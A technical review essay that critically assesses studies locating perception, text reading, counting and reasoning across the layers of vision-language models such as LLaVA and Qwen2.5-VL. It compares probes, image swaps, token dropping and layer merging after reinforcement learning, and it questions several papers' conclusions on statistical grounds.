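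*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison using three pairs of models. The models in each pair, such as LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Magma-8B, share a base language model but differ in vision encoder, connector and visual training. The attention heads that retrieve visual information were in similar positions in both models of a pair, and masking the positions identified in one model also affected the other's performance. So the base model seems to influence where visual processing happens. But both models in a pair inherit its pretrained weights as well as its architecture, and the result cannot separate their effects.

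Model size may matter less than model family. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared the layers at which interventions on visual concepts worked best. The pattern was similar in the 4-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 but different in other model families. The paper attributes this to training strategy and structure together, a more cautious explanation than Yu and Lee's.

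Song, Li and colleagues (2026) also found differences between model families in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, where they set the image tokens' hidden states to zero, one layer at a time, in seven models. In all seven, accuracy fell most at a few layers within roughly the first twenty. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT also lost accuracy at layer 29, while Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL did not. Song and colleagues interpret this late loss as the model reviewing the image before it answers, which would mean that layer 29 does more than format an answer. But zeroing the tokens a few layers earlier did little harm, even though that would also remove the image from layer 29 if the zeros carry over to later layers. The late loss may instead come from the abrupt change in the hidden states.

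Yu and Lee expect that models which combine image and text in other ways might blur the stages. A natural test would use models without a separate vision encoder, in which Harwath and colleagues looked for parts that fill the encoder's role.

### When a fixed probe fails

A probe that Yu and Lee trained on one question can fail on another even if the breed is just as readable as before. For a hidden state h, the probe's scores for the breeds are:

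scores = Wh + c

Suppose that rewording the question adds the same vector b to the last token's hidden state for every photograph. Then:

new scores = W(h + b) + c = (Wh + c) + Wb

The term Wb raises or lowers each breed's score by a fixed amount. If it favours beagles, the probe will predict "beagle" too often, even though the differences between the photographs are intact. Subtracting b would restore the old accuracy.

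Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that such shifts are common in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They gave three vision-language models and three text-only models the same material with different questions, then fitted mathematical maps from the last token's hidden state under one question to its state under another. Adding a fixed vector explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Rotating, stretching and mixing the dimensions explained smaller shares, mostly in middle and late layers. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested different models from Yu and Lee, and their paired questions usually differed by more than a synonym. Still, the 40% drop at layer 13 could be partly a shift of this kind, rather than a sign that the layer matches the image to the verb. Training new probes on the reworded question would settle this, but Yu and Lee trained theirs only on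 the original one.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results also weaken the case for a visual grounding stage. In early layers, changing the question altered the hidden states by only 0.01% to 1%, measured as squared distance relative to the states' squared size. The difference grew almost steadily with depth and reached 10% to 100% in the top layers. Text-only models showed the same pattern. Early layers respond weakly to a new question even when there is no image to ground, and the steady growth does not suggest a boundary between stages.

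The evidence for answer formatting is stronger. In LLaVA's late layers, the probes work again when the question is reworded with a synonym and the answer is still "yes", but not when the model is about to write "no" or "1". We would expect this if the last token's hidden state increasingly reflected the coming word, though these layers may still be doing other processing too.

### A question that needs little reasoning

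Every photograph shows a dog, so the correct answer to the original question is always "yes". The probes' training data therefore contains only one decision, and no probe could learn to distinguish between decisions. Yu and Lee have to use the effect of altered questions on the breed probes to infer where the decision forms. A more direct experiment would mix photographs of dogs and planes and train a probe on the model's answer.

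The model also does not need the breed to answer. Information can reach the last token even when the question doesn't ask for it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte showed LLaVA-OneVision photographs and asked it for the capital of France. At layer 22 of 28, they rotated, rescaled and shifted the last token's hidden state, using a map fitted on other photographs, and the model gave a number of people instead of "Paris". In five of the seven examples they print, this number matched the one the model gave when they inserted the hidden state from a real counting question. When they only added a fixed vector, the model answered "two" for photographs with quite different counts. The last token therefore probably carried information about the number of people even though the model was about to answer "Paris". Being able to read the breed from LLaVA's layers 12 to 15 is similarly weak evidence about what is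 decided in those layers. Xu and colleagues' comparison of probes with state replacement in newer models is another reason for caution.

Most importantly, "semantic reasoning" here means deciding whether a photograph shows an animal, which does not require comparing quantities or combining several facts. Many researchers would call that recognition, and so perception. All the work before answer formatting could therefore be perception as other studies define it, and the experiment cannot show whether reasoning in the fuller sense comes later. A more modest reading, that the middle layers are critical for the interaction of image and text, is easier to defend. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) cites Yu and Lee among several studies that find this.

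### Work that happens at the image tokens

Rewording the question cannot reveal what happens in LLaVA-1.5's image tokens at any layer, because their hidden states do not depend on the question.

In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) built models following the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and trained probes on the image tokens to label each patch as wall, floor, sky or one of 147 other classes. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100. With the CLIP encoder, the score was 34.4 at the encoder's output, fell to 33.2 after the connector, and rose to 40.7 inside the language model. Most of the gain came in the early layers, before the score levelled off in the middle-to-late ones.

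To find the cause, Wu and colleagues stopped image tokens from attending to patches that the probe had labelled correctly. Mistakes in other patches then lasted longer, so part of the improvement comes from image tokens exchanging information. The improvement also depends on the encoder, and with SigLIP, another common one, the score peaked at layer 12 and then declined. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise found that visual information builds up across the layers and later drops. In either case, perception can continue to improve while the last token, by Yu and Lee's account, is already processing the words of the question.

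It is less clear whether the earliest layers are needed. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image tokens could skip the first six layers with no loss on general tasks and some improvement on tasks that depend on spatial detail. The last token then cannot collect anything from them in layers 1 to 4, so grounding at that depth seems unnecessary for these tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the steep early gains that Wu and colleagues measured, unless cleaner patch labels contribute little to the final answers or later layers can make up for the missing work.

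The last token may also receive visual information late. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the hidden states of the question tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B with states from a run on a different image. When the model had to name an object in a photograph, 96.7% of its answers still matched the image it had received. The object's identity had stayed in the image tokens, and the last token received it directly from them in later layers. A probe on the last token would therefore detect the object only after that transfer, even if the image tokens had held its identity for many layers. For questions about the position of one object relative to another, 91.4% of the answers instead matched the image that the replacement states came from. Salazar and colleagues replicated their main findings in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

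The route also depends on whether the prompt lists the permitted answers. When it did, object identity passed through the question tokens as well. All of Yu and Lee's prompts listed the permitted answers, so an open question such as "What is in this image?" might produce different curves. Paraphrasing the question left the main route unchanged, so if a probe fails after one verb is changed, the hidden state may have changed even though the model still uses the image in much the same way.

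## Swapping the image at a single layer

Yu and Lee changed the question and inferred the layers' roles from the effect on a probe. Changing the image at only one layer gives more direct evidence of where a model uses the image. In *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (NeurIPS, 2025), Shi, Yu and Yang used this method to make the strongest case for sharp localisation. They conclude that a vision-language model performs each visual function, such as counting objects or reading text, in a block of only two or three layers.

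### One pair of images, step by step

In each layer, attention computes a key and a value from every token's hidden state. The key determines how much weight later tokens give to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. The model stores both to avoid recomputing them for every new token, and Shi and colleagues alter these stored keys and values.

Suppose image A shows three cubes, image B shows five in an otherwise similar scene, and the question is how many cubes there are. A researcher would test layer 12 of a 28-layer model as follows.

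1. Run the model on image A and the question, storing the keys and values of the image tokens at all 28 layers.
2. Do the same with image B.
3. Copy B's image keys and values at layer 12 into A's store, leaving the other 27 layers and all the text tokens as they were.
4. Let the model generate its answer. It now attends to five cubes at layer 12 and to three cubes everywhere else.

If the answer is no longer "three", the pair counts as changed. Repeating this for many pairs gives the layer's change rate.

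When the swap takes place, the question tokens have already taken in the relevant information from image A. The change rate therefore reflects only what the tokens that produce the answer take directly from the image at that layer. It misses information that reaches them through the question tokens, as it would for the relative-position questions that Salazar and colleagues studied.

The swap also differs from ordinary state replacement, which affects every layer after the replacement. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* uses this kind of replacement to divide a model into thirds. The table shows which image the answering tokens can attend to in each kind of test at layer k.

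| Test | Before layer k | At layer k | After layer k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer swap | A | B | A |
| State replacement | A | B | B |
| Dropping image tokens | A | None | None |

If a model took the count from the image only at layer 12, the swap would produce a single spike there. State replacement would change the answer at every layer up to 12 and at none after it.

### Four functions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B

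Shi and colleagues built a separate set of image pairs for each function and tested them mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Function | How the two images differ | What counts as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | A photograph with the object, and a blank canvas | The model answers that the object is absent | Strongest in layers 0–10, with some effect at almost all layers |
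| Counting | Mainly in the number of objects of one type | The number changes | Peak near layer 12, 87.4% |
| Locating an object | In the object's position on a clean background | The predicted box matches the object's position in the other image | Peak at layer 18, 100% |
| Reading text | In the word on a blank canvas | The output text changes | Peak at layer 22, 92.8% |

The result for locating objects is the most convincing. A changed answer counted only if the predicted box and the box from the other image overlapped by more than half of their combined area, so a swap that merely disrupted the model's output would not have counted. At layer 18, the answer matched the swapped-in image in every pair, although the other 27 layers still supplied the original.

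For counting and reading, any different answer was scored as a change. If the model said "four" after a swap from three cubes to five, the pair would be scored as changed although the answer matched neither image. Xu and colleagues used control donors to measure how often a swap by itself disturbs the answer, but Shi and colleagues did not. The low change rates at most other layers are some evidence that swapping alone rarely changes the answer, but layer 22 could be more sensitive to disturbance than its neighbours.

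Recognition may seem to be spread across more layers than counting partly because its test changes more of the image. The recognition test replaces the whole photograph with a blank canvas, while the counting pairs keep most of the scene. A fairer comparison would swap a cat for a dog of the same size in the same place.

Change rates also tend to make a function seem to occupy fewer layers than it does. In the invented example below, five layers contribute to the model's preference for "three" over "five", and swapping the image at a layer reverses the sign of that layer's contribution.

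| Layer | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "three" | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total after a swap at this layer | −2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Does the answer change? | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The unaltered total is 10. The change rate would be 100% at layer 12 and zero at the other four layers, even though those four supply 40% of the preference. Shi and colleagues' measure therefore supports only the claim that no layer outside the peak can change many answers alone, which is weaker than their claim that those layers "contribute negligibly".

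### Which layers count?

Shi and colleagues give three different locations for counting. In the results, it peaks around layer 12, but in the introduction they restrict it to layers 14 to 16. In the section on fine-tuning, they list 12 of the 28 layers (10 to 17 and 20 to 23) as those where swaps changed the count at all. The locations for text reading agree better, with a peak at layer 22 and a stated range of 22 to 24.

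*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used state replacement to study counting in the same model, with 100 pairs of images that showed different numbers of black dots in a matching layout. Replacing the image tokens' hidden states changed the model's count at a high, steady rate until about layer 15, after which the effect fell sharply. Replacing the last prompt token's state became effective instead, most of all at layer 23. Che and colleagues conclude that the count passes from the image tokens to the last token across layers 15 to 22.

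If the answering token had finished collecting the count at layer 12, replacing the image tokens at layer 13 or 14 would have come too late to change the answer. These results therefore fit a range starting at 14 better than a peak at 12. The two papers used different images (Shi and colleagues used rendered scenes of solid objects), and they may number layers from different starting points, though that numbering difference would explain a gap of only one layer. Che and colleagues also found that replacing the question tokens had almost no effect. The count evidently moves directly from the image tokens to the answering token, which a single-layer swap can detect, so an undetected route through the question does not explain the disagreement.

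### Dropping the image tokens from a given layer onwards

Ordinary benchmark questions rarely come with a matching second image, so Shi and colleagues tested them differently. They dropped all the image tokens from a chosen layer onward and measured accuracy. The table shows some of the results in percent. It covers MMMU, which asks college-level questions, CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial judgement, and three benchmarks that require reading text or charts.

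| Model and layers without image tokens | MMMU | CV-Bench | TextVQA | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 50.7 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Last 4 of 28 | 50.8 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 82.7 |
| Last 8 | 50.6 | 80.6 | 15.3 | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| Last 12 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 17.4 |
| Last 18 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 34.7 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 33.0 | 22.0 |
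| Last 8 of 32 | 34.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 31.7 | 21.0 |
| Last 16 | 34.3 | 53.7 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Last 20 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 13.8 |
| Last 24 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 12.8 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, access to the image in layers 21 to 24 adds 58.8 points on TextVQA, which agrees well with the swap peak at layer 22. CV-Bench scores first fall when the image tokens are also removed from layers 17 to 20, around the peak for locating objects. The order of the functions is similar in LLaVA-1.5, which also loses text reading before spatial judgement, but their depth differs. Most of the loss on TextVQA comes from layers 17 to 24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, a relative depth of 53% to 75%, compared with 75% to 86% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

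The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 36 layers, needs the image at many different depths to answer questions about charts, so it does not fit the pattern of blocks of two or three layers. Its ChartQA score falls from 83.4 to 78.6 without image tokens in the last four layers, to 60.0 without them in the last eight, and to 13.0 without them in the last sixteen.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, ran a similar test to find the layer after which a model no longer needs its image tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this was about layer 20 on three general benchmarks and about layer 27 on TextVQA and OCRBench. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was about layer 15 and layer 24, respectively. Reading text again requires image tokens in later layers than other tasks do, but in Qwen it requires them beyond the range of 22 to 24 that Shi and colleagues give. This is consistent with Shi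 and colleagues' own model losing 8.7 points on TextVQA without image tokens in the last four layers. *Find the Fungible* (2026) also reports that text-heavy benchmarks need image tokens beyond layer 25, where an existing speed-up method removes them all from LLaVA-1.5-7B. It therefore recommends choosing the cut-off layer separately for each input.

The flat MMMU scores are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5 scores 33.9 with image tokens in only its first eight layers and 34.7 with them throughout, so its MMMU score hardly depends on access to the image in later layers. But dropping image tokens leaves the layers themselves intact, so late layers could still combine image information that had passed into the text tokens earlier. The test therefore does not show which layers do the reasoning.

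Answer length may explain part of the contrast, since *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* found that longer outputs were more sensitive to the early loss of image tokens. Multiple-choice benchmarks require a single letter, while TextVQA answers are often names or phrases several tokens long. In the swap experiment, the recognition and counting questions likewise have one-word answers, while locating an object requires a set of coordinates. Asking which of two words appears in the image, with "A" or "B" as the answer, would test reading without a long output.

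The same paper also suggests that a model may take information from the image tokens at a later layer than the one where they first represent it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers combined image tokens from an early layer with text tokens from a later one and let the model continue. Its captions kept nearly the same meaning however far apart the layers were. Captions are only a loose test of whether this also holds for text written in an image. If it does, layer 22 is probably where the answering tokens collect the word, and the image tokens may have represented it much earlier.

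### Reading text at the depth of reasoning

Even if each function occupied a narrow block of layers, no single boundary would separate perception from reasoning. Reading a word off a canvas is perception by any ordinary definition, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B does it at layer 22 of 28. Yu and Lee assigned layers 21 to 28 of its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B, to answer formatting. They gave the same role to layers 16 to 32 of LLaVA-1.5, which include all the layers where Shi and colleagues found the largest losses in text reading. The middle-to-late region that Chen and colleagues assigned to reasoning in LLaVA-NeXT-8B covers much of the same relative depth. Editing the last third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to change how it reasons would risk damaging its ability to read.

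The swap experiment has no task designed to isolate reasoning, so it cannot show whether reasoning comes before, after or between these blocks. Whether counting is perception or reasoning is also open to dispute. Shi and colleagues call it a visual function, while Che and colleagues use it to test visual reasoning because the model has to identify each object and then add them up.

If a model read text from an image only in its late layers, it would have few layers left to reason about that text. For example, to say which of two printed prices is lower, a model has to read both numbers before it can compare them. If it read them at layer 22, only six layers would remain for the comparison. The model may read numbers earlier when it has to compare them than when it has to copy them, but Shi and colleagues tested only the transcription of words.

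### Where text in images enters the language stream

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for the layers where information about written text starts to affect a model's output. They took photographs containing signs, labels or screens and made copies with the text painted out. At each layer, they subtracted the hidden state for the altered photograph from the one for the original. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, one direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation at layer 17.

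The intervention is the subtraction that Barez and colleagues describe, applied to several leading directions p₁, p₂ and so on in each token's hidden state h:

h′ = h − (h·p₁)p₁ − (h·p₂)p₂ − …

Removing the text directions lowered reading accuracy on new photographs by up to 69.6 points. Removing directions obtained by painting out random areas without text lowered it by only 0.1 points, so damage from the painting itself is unlikely to explain the result. The most sensitive layers differed greatly between models.

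| Model | Layers | Most sensitive layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 16–20 | 44–56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 17 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 8–15 and 25–26 | 29–54% and 89–93% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 32 | 3–9 | 9–28% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 36 | 2–3 | 6–8% |

Steinberg and Gal describe these as depth bands rather than single layers. The peak also moves with the kind of text. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was at layer 18 for the photographs, layer 30 for the mixed collection OCRBench, and layer 4 for infographics, even though the researchers always removed directions learned from the same photographs. If the model read text at one fixed layer, the peak should not move like this.

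They attribute the differences between models to design. Qwen3-VL's DeepStack entries might delay text reading, while Phi-4 and InternVL receive the whole image before the first layer. But Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 also receive the whole image before the first layer, and both still need their image tokens in late layers to read text. Du and colleagues also found that the later DeepStack entries had no effect on colour answers in Qwen3-VL-8B.

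The disagreement more likely arises because the tests measure different things. Removing a direction at layer 2 also deprives later layers of its information, unless they can restore it. An early peak may therefore show where text information is easiest to delete, even if the answering tokens collect it much later. Results from InternVL3.5-4B support this reading. Removing one direction at layers 2 and 3 lowered text reading by 76.8 points, but it also cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 15.0%, so the direction evidently carried much more than text. Removing five directions at layers 19 to 22 lowered text reading by 73.2 points and spatial accuracy by only 3.7. These later layers, which Steinberg and Gal treat as a control, are therefore a better candidate for text-specific processing than layers 2 and 3.

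They also report that removing three text directions at layers 16 to 20 raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at counting objects from 91.4% to 98.3%. This would suggest that text and counting compete within the same layers. However, two tables in the paper give different figures for several of the smaller gains. When five directions are removed at layer 19, one table implies an improvement of 4.8 points and the other gives 0.2.

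Reading may come late in Qwen2.5-VL because transcribing a word largely means copying it into the output. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) separately identified the attention heads that Qwen2-VL-2B uses to transcribe images and those it uses to copy a passage from a long text. The two top-20 lists shared 13 to 17 heads, depending on whether the image contained plain text, a table or a formula. Disabling the top 20 text-copying heads raised the transcription error on images of plain text from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is perfect.

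Huangfu and colleagues also made a much finer swap, using image pairs that differed in a single character. They replaced only the values at that character's position in the shared heads and kept the attention weights fixed. For plain text, this moved the scores towards the other character by 4.5 points on average, compared with 0.7 for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Replacing values elsewhere in the image had almost no effect, so general disturbance cannot explain the shift. But the swap did not change which character the model preferred. These heads carry part of the information, and a measure that counted only changed answers would have missed their contribution.

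### Training only the counting layers

If a function has its own layers, training only those layers should improve the function more efficiently than training the whole model. Shi and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. They used spatial questions about single images and applied LoRA to all layers, to only the counting layers, or to all layers except those. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as well as counting accuracy for the 3B model.

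| Layers trained | Counting, 3B | Counting, 7B | CV-Bench average, 7B | Other benchmarks, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 68.0 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| All | 70.6 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| All except the counting layers | 70.3 | 69.0 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Counting layers only | 72.3 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 75.0 |

Training only the counting layers gave the best counting score in both models. In the 7B model, it raised the score by 4.6 points, compared with 1.0 for training the other layers. That comparison is fair in terms of parameter count, since both versions trained a number of parameters equal to about 0.9% of the model's total. The advantage over training every layer was smaller, at 1.7 points in each model, and the paper gives no error bars. There may be no advantage on CV-Bench as a whole, since simple averages of the four published sub-scores are 85.5 for the counting layers and 85.4 for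 all layers.

The experiment supports a broad band of layers better than a narrow block. The counting layers that Shi and colleagues list for this experiment make up over 40% of the 7B model, and most are in the middle. Training an equally large middle block that excludes the supposed peak would show whether the peak matters. In the 3B model, training everything except the counting layers raised the counting score by 2.2 points, nearly as much as training the whole model. As with fact editing in text models, the layers where training improves counting most need not be the ones the model normally uses to count.

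Shi and colleagues also used layers to choose training data. For each example, they calculated how much the probability of the correct answer rose when the model could use image tokens up to layer k instead of only up to layer k − 1:

R(k) = P(answer | image tokens up to layer k) / P(answer | image tokens up to layer k − 1)

They grouped examples by the layer with the highest ratio and sampled evenly from the groups. A model trained on 20% of LLaVA's 665,000 training examples, chosen this way, kept 99.5% of full performance on benchmarks that depend on shallow layers and 97.4% on those that depend on deep ones. A model trained on a random 20% kept 97.3% and 93.1%. The ratio evidently contains useful information about what an example requires. Some of the gain could also come from the greater variety produced by sampling evenly. A comparison with groups based on something other than depth,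 such as question type, would help to settle this.

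## Dividing the model into thirds

Whereas Shi and colleagues chose which layers to train, Li, Li and Zhou let training change every layer in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* and then looked for where the useful changes occurred. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks the results, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually apply it after a supervised stage, in which the model imitates worked solutions. Scores on visual mathematics tend to rise with each stage, but the gains could come from better diagram reading or better calculation. If perception and reasoning occupied different layers, the location of the useful changes would help identify which had improved.

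Li, Li and Zhou therefore first worked out what the layers do before this training. They divided the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B into an early third (layers 0 to 9), a middle third (10 to 18) and a late third (19 to 27). They concluded that early layers handle simple recognition, middle layers handle harder visual work, and late layers do most of the reasoning.

### Two measurements without a common scale

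To locate vision, Li, Li and Zhou swapped image tokens and measured change rates, using the same four kinds of image pairs as Shi and colleagues. To locate reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while the model solved text-only mathematics problems, as Nepal and colleagues had done, and recorded the error rate. Swapping wouldn't work here because no identifiable set of tokens carries reasoning. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500, which contains competition problems. Errors rose most when they skipped late layers.

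The change rate from swapping and the error rate from skipping are both percentages, but they measure different things. Swapping leaves the layer working and gives it a different image, while skipping removes everything the layer adds to every token. Their baselines also differ, because a swap with no effect gives a change rate of 0%, while a skip with no effect leaves the error rate where it was, perhaps at 30%. A point where the two curves cross would therefore have no particular meaning.

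The tasks also differ, and because the reasoning test contains no images, it can't show where the model compares two bars in a chart. The swap test doesn't show which layers the model needs for vision, since a layer could improve the image tokens without passing anything directly to the answer. Skipping the same layers on visual questions would have made the two curves easier to compare.

The limit of 128 tokens per answer also makes the reasoning curve less reliable. Many worked solutions to competition problems are longer than that, and an answer cut off before the result would count as wrong. Skipping a layer could therefore raise the error rate just by making the model wordier, without reducing its mathematical ability.

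Li, Li and Zhou say that their regions are a frame of reference "rather than precise architectural boundaries". They chose equal thirds for convenience, following earlier work, so their experiments did not determine the boundaries at layers 10 and 19. Their placement of reasoning may not hold outside the Qwen family, the only one they tested. Nepal and colleagues found that layers 15 and 18 of 32 were critical for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, and both would fall in the middle third.

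### Which third reads text?

Li, Li and Zhou place text reading, counting and locating objects in the early and middle thirds. Shi and colleagues found swap peaks for counting and locating objects near layers 12 and 18, which fits this placement. But their peak for reading text is at layer 22, in the late third, which is supposed to specialise in reasoning.

The disagreement may come from a difference in the swap. In their appendix, Li, Li and Zhou describe ordinary state replacement, which also passes the second image's information to all later layers. With this swap, the change rate would be high throughout the early and middle thirds if the answering token collected a word at layer 22. Such a curve would agree with Shi and colleagues' peak and would not show that the model reads text early.

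However, *Frankenstein-Analysis*, the guide to the study's published code, describes swapping the stored keys and values at each layer, as Shi and colleagues did. That method should have reproduced the late peak, so it is unclear whether the two studies' findings about the model conflict or are the same result under different names.

The late third probably isn't reserved for reasoning. Nepal and colleagues found that the critical layer for mathematics was layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B, the text model from which Qwen2.5-VL-7B descends. Shi and colleagues place text reading in the same range, at layers 22 to 24.

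### Three scores

To separate seeing from calculating, Li, Li and Zhou replaced overall accuracy with three scores, each the percentage of questions that meet a condition.

| Score | Questions | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | General questions from MathVista | Right with the image, wrong with a black image in its place |
| Vision-to-reasoning alignment | Mathematical questions from MathVista | Right with the image, and also right with a black image and a written description |
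| Reasoning | MATH-500, text only | Right |

The vision score excludes questions that the model can answer without the image, so it can fall even when the model's perception is unchanged. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 15 of those 60 with a black image too. Its vision score is 45. If training improves its guessing so that it answers 20 of the same 60 with a black image, the score drops to 40.

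Alignment is meant to measure whether the model reasons equally well from an image and from a description of it. A problem counts only if the model answers both versions correctly, so the score also rises when the model gets better at mathematics. A model that could solve only half of the described problems would score at most 50, however well it used images. If training raised that share to 60%, alignment could rise by 10 points without any change in how the model connects vision to reasoning.

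### Combining thirds from two models

Li, Li and Zhou applied the scores to three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1, all of which start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each recipe, they took the model after supervised training and replaced one or more thirds of its layers with the corresponding layers from the model after reinforcement learning. They copied whole layers unchanged, unlike Chen and colleagues, who had averaged the weights of two models.

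The table gives vision, alignment and reasoning, in that order. Before either stage of training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38, 46 and 63.

| Thirds taken from the model after reinforcement learning | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 / 55 / 78 | 44 / 46 / 60 | 40 / 56 / 81 |
| Early | 45 / 57 / 73 | 45 / 56 / 79 | 37 / 56 / 85 |
| Middle | 44 / 58 / 80 | 41 / 52 / 56 | 40 / 60 / 86 |
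| Late | 48 / 58 / 73 | 41 / 50 / 64 | 42 / 58 / 84 |
| Early and middle | 45 / 63 / 78 | 45 / 50 / 64 | 41 / 58 / 84 |
| Middle and late | 42 / 59 / 81 | 37 / 51 / 61 | 42 / 59 / 85 |
| Early and late | 40 / 55 / 73 | 43 / 57 / 72 | 46 / 51 / 88 |
| All | 42 / 61 / 78 | 50 / 54 / 62 | 35 / 59 / 88 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the gains come from the middle and late thirds. Taking both thirds from the trained model raised alignment by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three recipes, and reasoning by 3, 1 and 4. No other partial combination improved both scores in all three recipes.

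The early and middle thirds together came very close to the middle and late thirds, however. They raised alignment by 8, 4 and 2 points, which was more on average than the middle and late thirds did. They raised reasoning by 4 points in MMR1 and 3 in ReVisual-R1 and left it unchanged in OpenMMReasoner. The case for the late third over the early one thus depends on a difference of a few points in one recipe.

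The MMR1 results contradict the conclusion more directly. Replacing only the early third raised the reasoning score from 60 to 79, which is 17 points above the fully trained model. Replacing the middle and late thirds raised it to 61. It seems unlikely that the early layers learned that much mathematics and the other layers cancelled it. Perhaps the combined model wrote solutions that were shorter or easier to grade, but the scores don't show whether it did.

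Because the experiment covers all eight combinations, it is possible to estimate the average effect of each third. For the late third, one takes the four models that include the trained version, averages their scores and subtracts the average of the other four. The same calculation for each third gives these differences in points:

| Recipe and score | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, alignment | +1.5 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
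| OpenMMReasoner, reasoning | −2.5 | +5.0 | −1.0 |
| MMR1, alignment | +4.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| MMR1, reasoning | +9.0 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| ReVisual-R1, alignment | −2.3 | +3.8 | −0.8 |
| ReVisual-R1, reasoning | +2.3 | +1.3 | +2.3 |

The middle third is the most likely source of the alignment gains, with clear effects in two recipes. The late third contributes little to either score. No third consistently helps reasoning.

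The reasoning gain was hard to locate partly because it was small. From the supervised model to the fully trained one, the reasoning score stayed at 78 in OpenMMReasoner, rose by 2 points in MMR1 and rose by 7 in ReVisual-R1. All the scores are whole numbers, so Li, Li and Zhou either rounded them or used about 100 questions per test. The standard error of a score would be 4 to 5 points with 100 questions and about 2 with the full question sets. Most of the differences that support their conclusion are no larger than the standard error.

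The recipes also use different training data at each stage. According to *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), ReVisual-R1 uses only text in its supervised stage. It then applies reinforcement learning to questions with images, and later to text alone, with the vision encoder frozen. This may explain why its reasoning score was already 81 after the first stage, and why its vision score fell from 40 to 35 afterwards. Changes shared by all three recipes would be good evidence of a general effect of reinforcement learning, but the estimates above show hardly any such changes.

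### Freezing a third during training

Layers that have trained together may work badly when separated, so some of the losses in merged models may come from this mismatch. Li, Li and Zhou avoided this problem in a second experiment by repeating the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen, so that the other layers could adapt to them from the start. The frozen layers still processed every input, but their weights stayed the same.

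This experiment used the OpenMMReasoner recipe on a smaller model. The starting model was based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, according to its published description, AIcell's *qwen2 5vl 3b sft*. This helps explain why its reasoning score was only 26, compared with 78 for the larger model. The last three columns give accuracy on three collections of visual mathematics questions.

| Model | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
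|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| After, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| After, early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| After, middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| After, late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude from these results that the gains depend on changing the middle and late layers, and write that freezing the late third eliminates them. The numbers do not support this. With the late third frozen, reasoning still rose from 26 to 34, the same as in full training, and alignment gained six points instead of eight. With the middle third frozen, reasoning reached 38, the highest score in the table.

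Freezing the early third gave slightly better results than full training on every measure except MathVerse, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to need to change the early layers. The reasoning score doesn't seem to depend on changing any particular third, since it improved whichever one was frozen, apparently through changes to the other two. Training only one third at a time would show whether any of them is sufficient alone.

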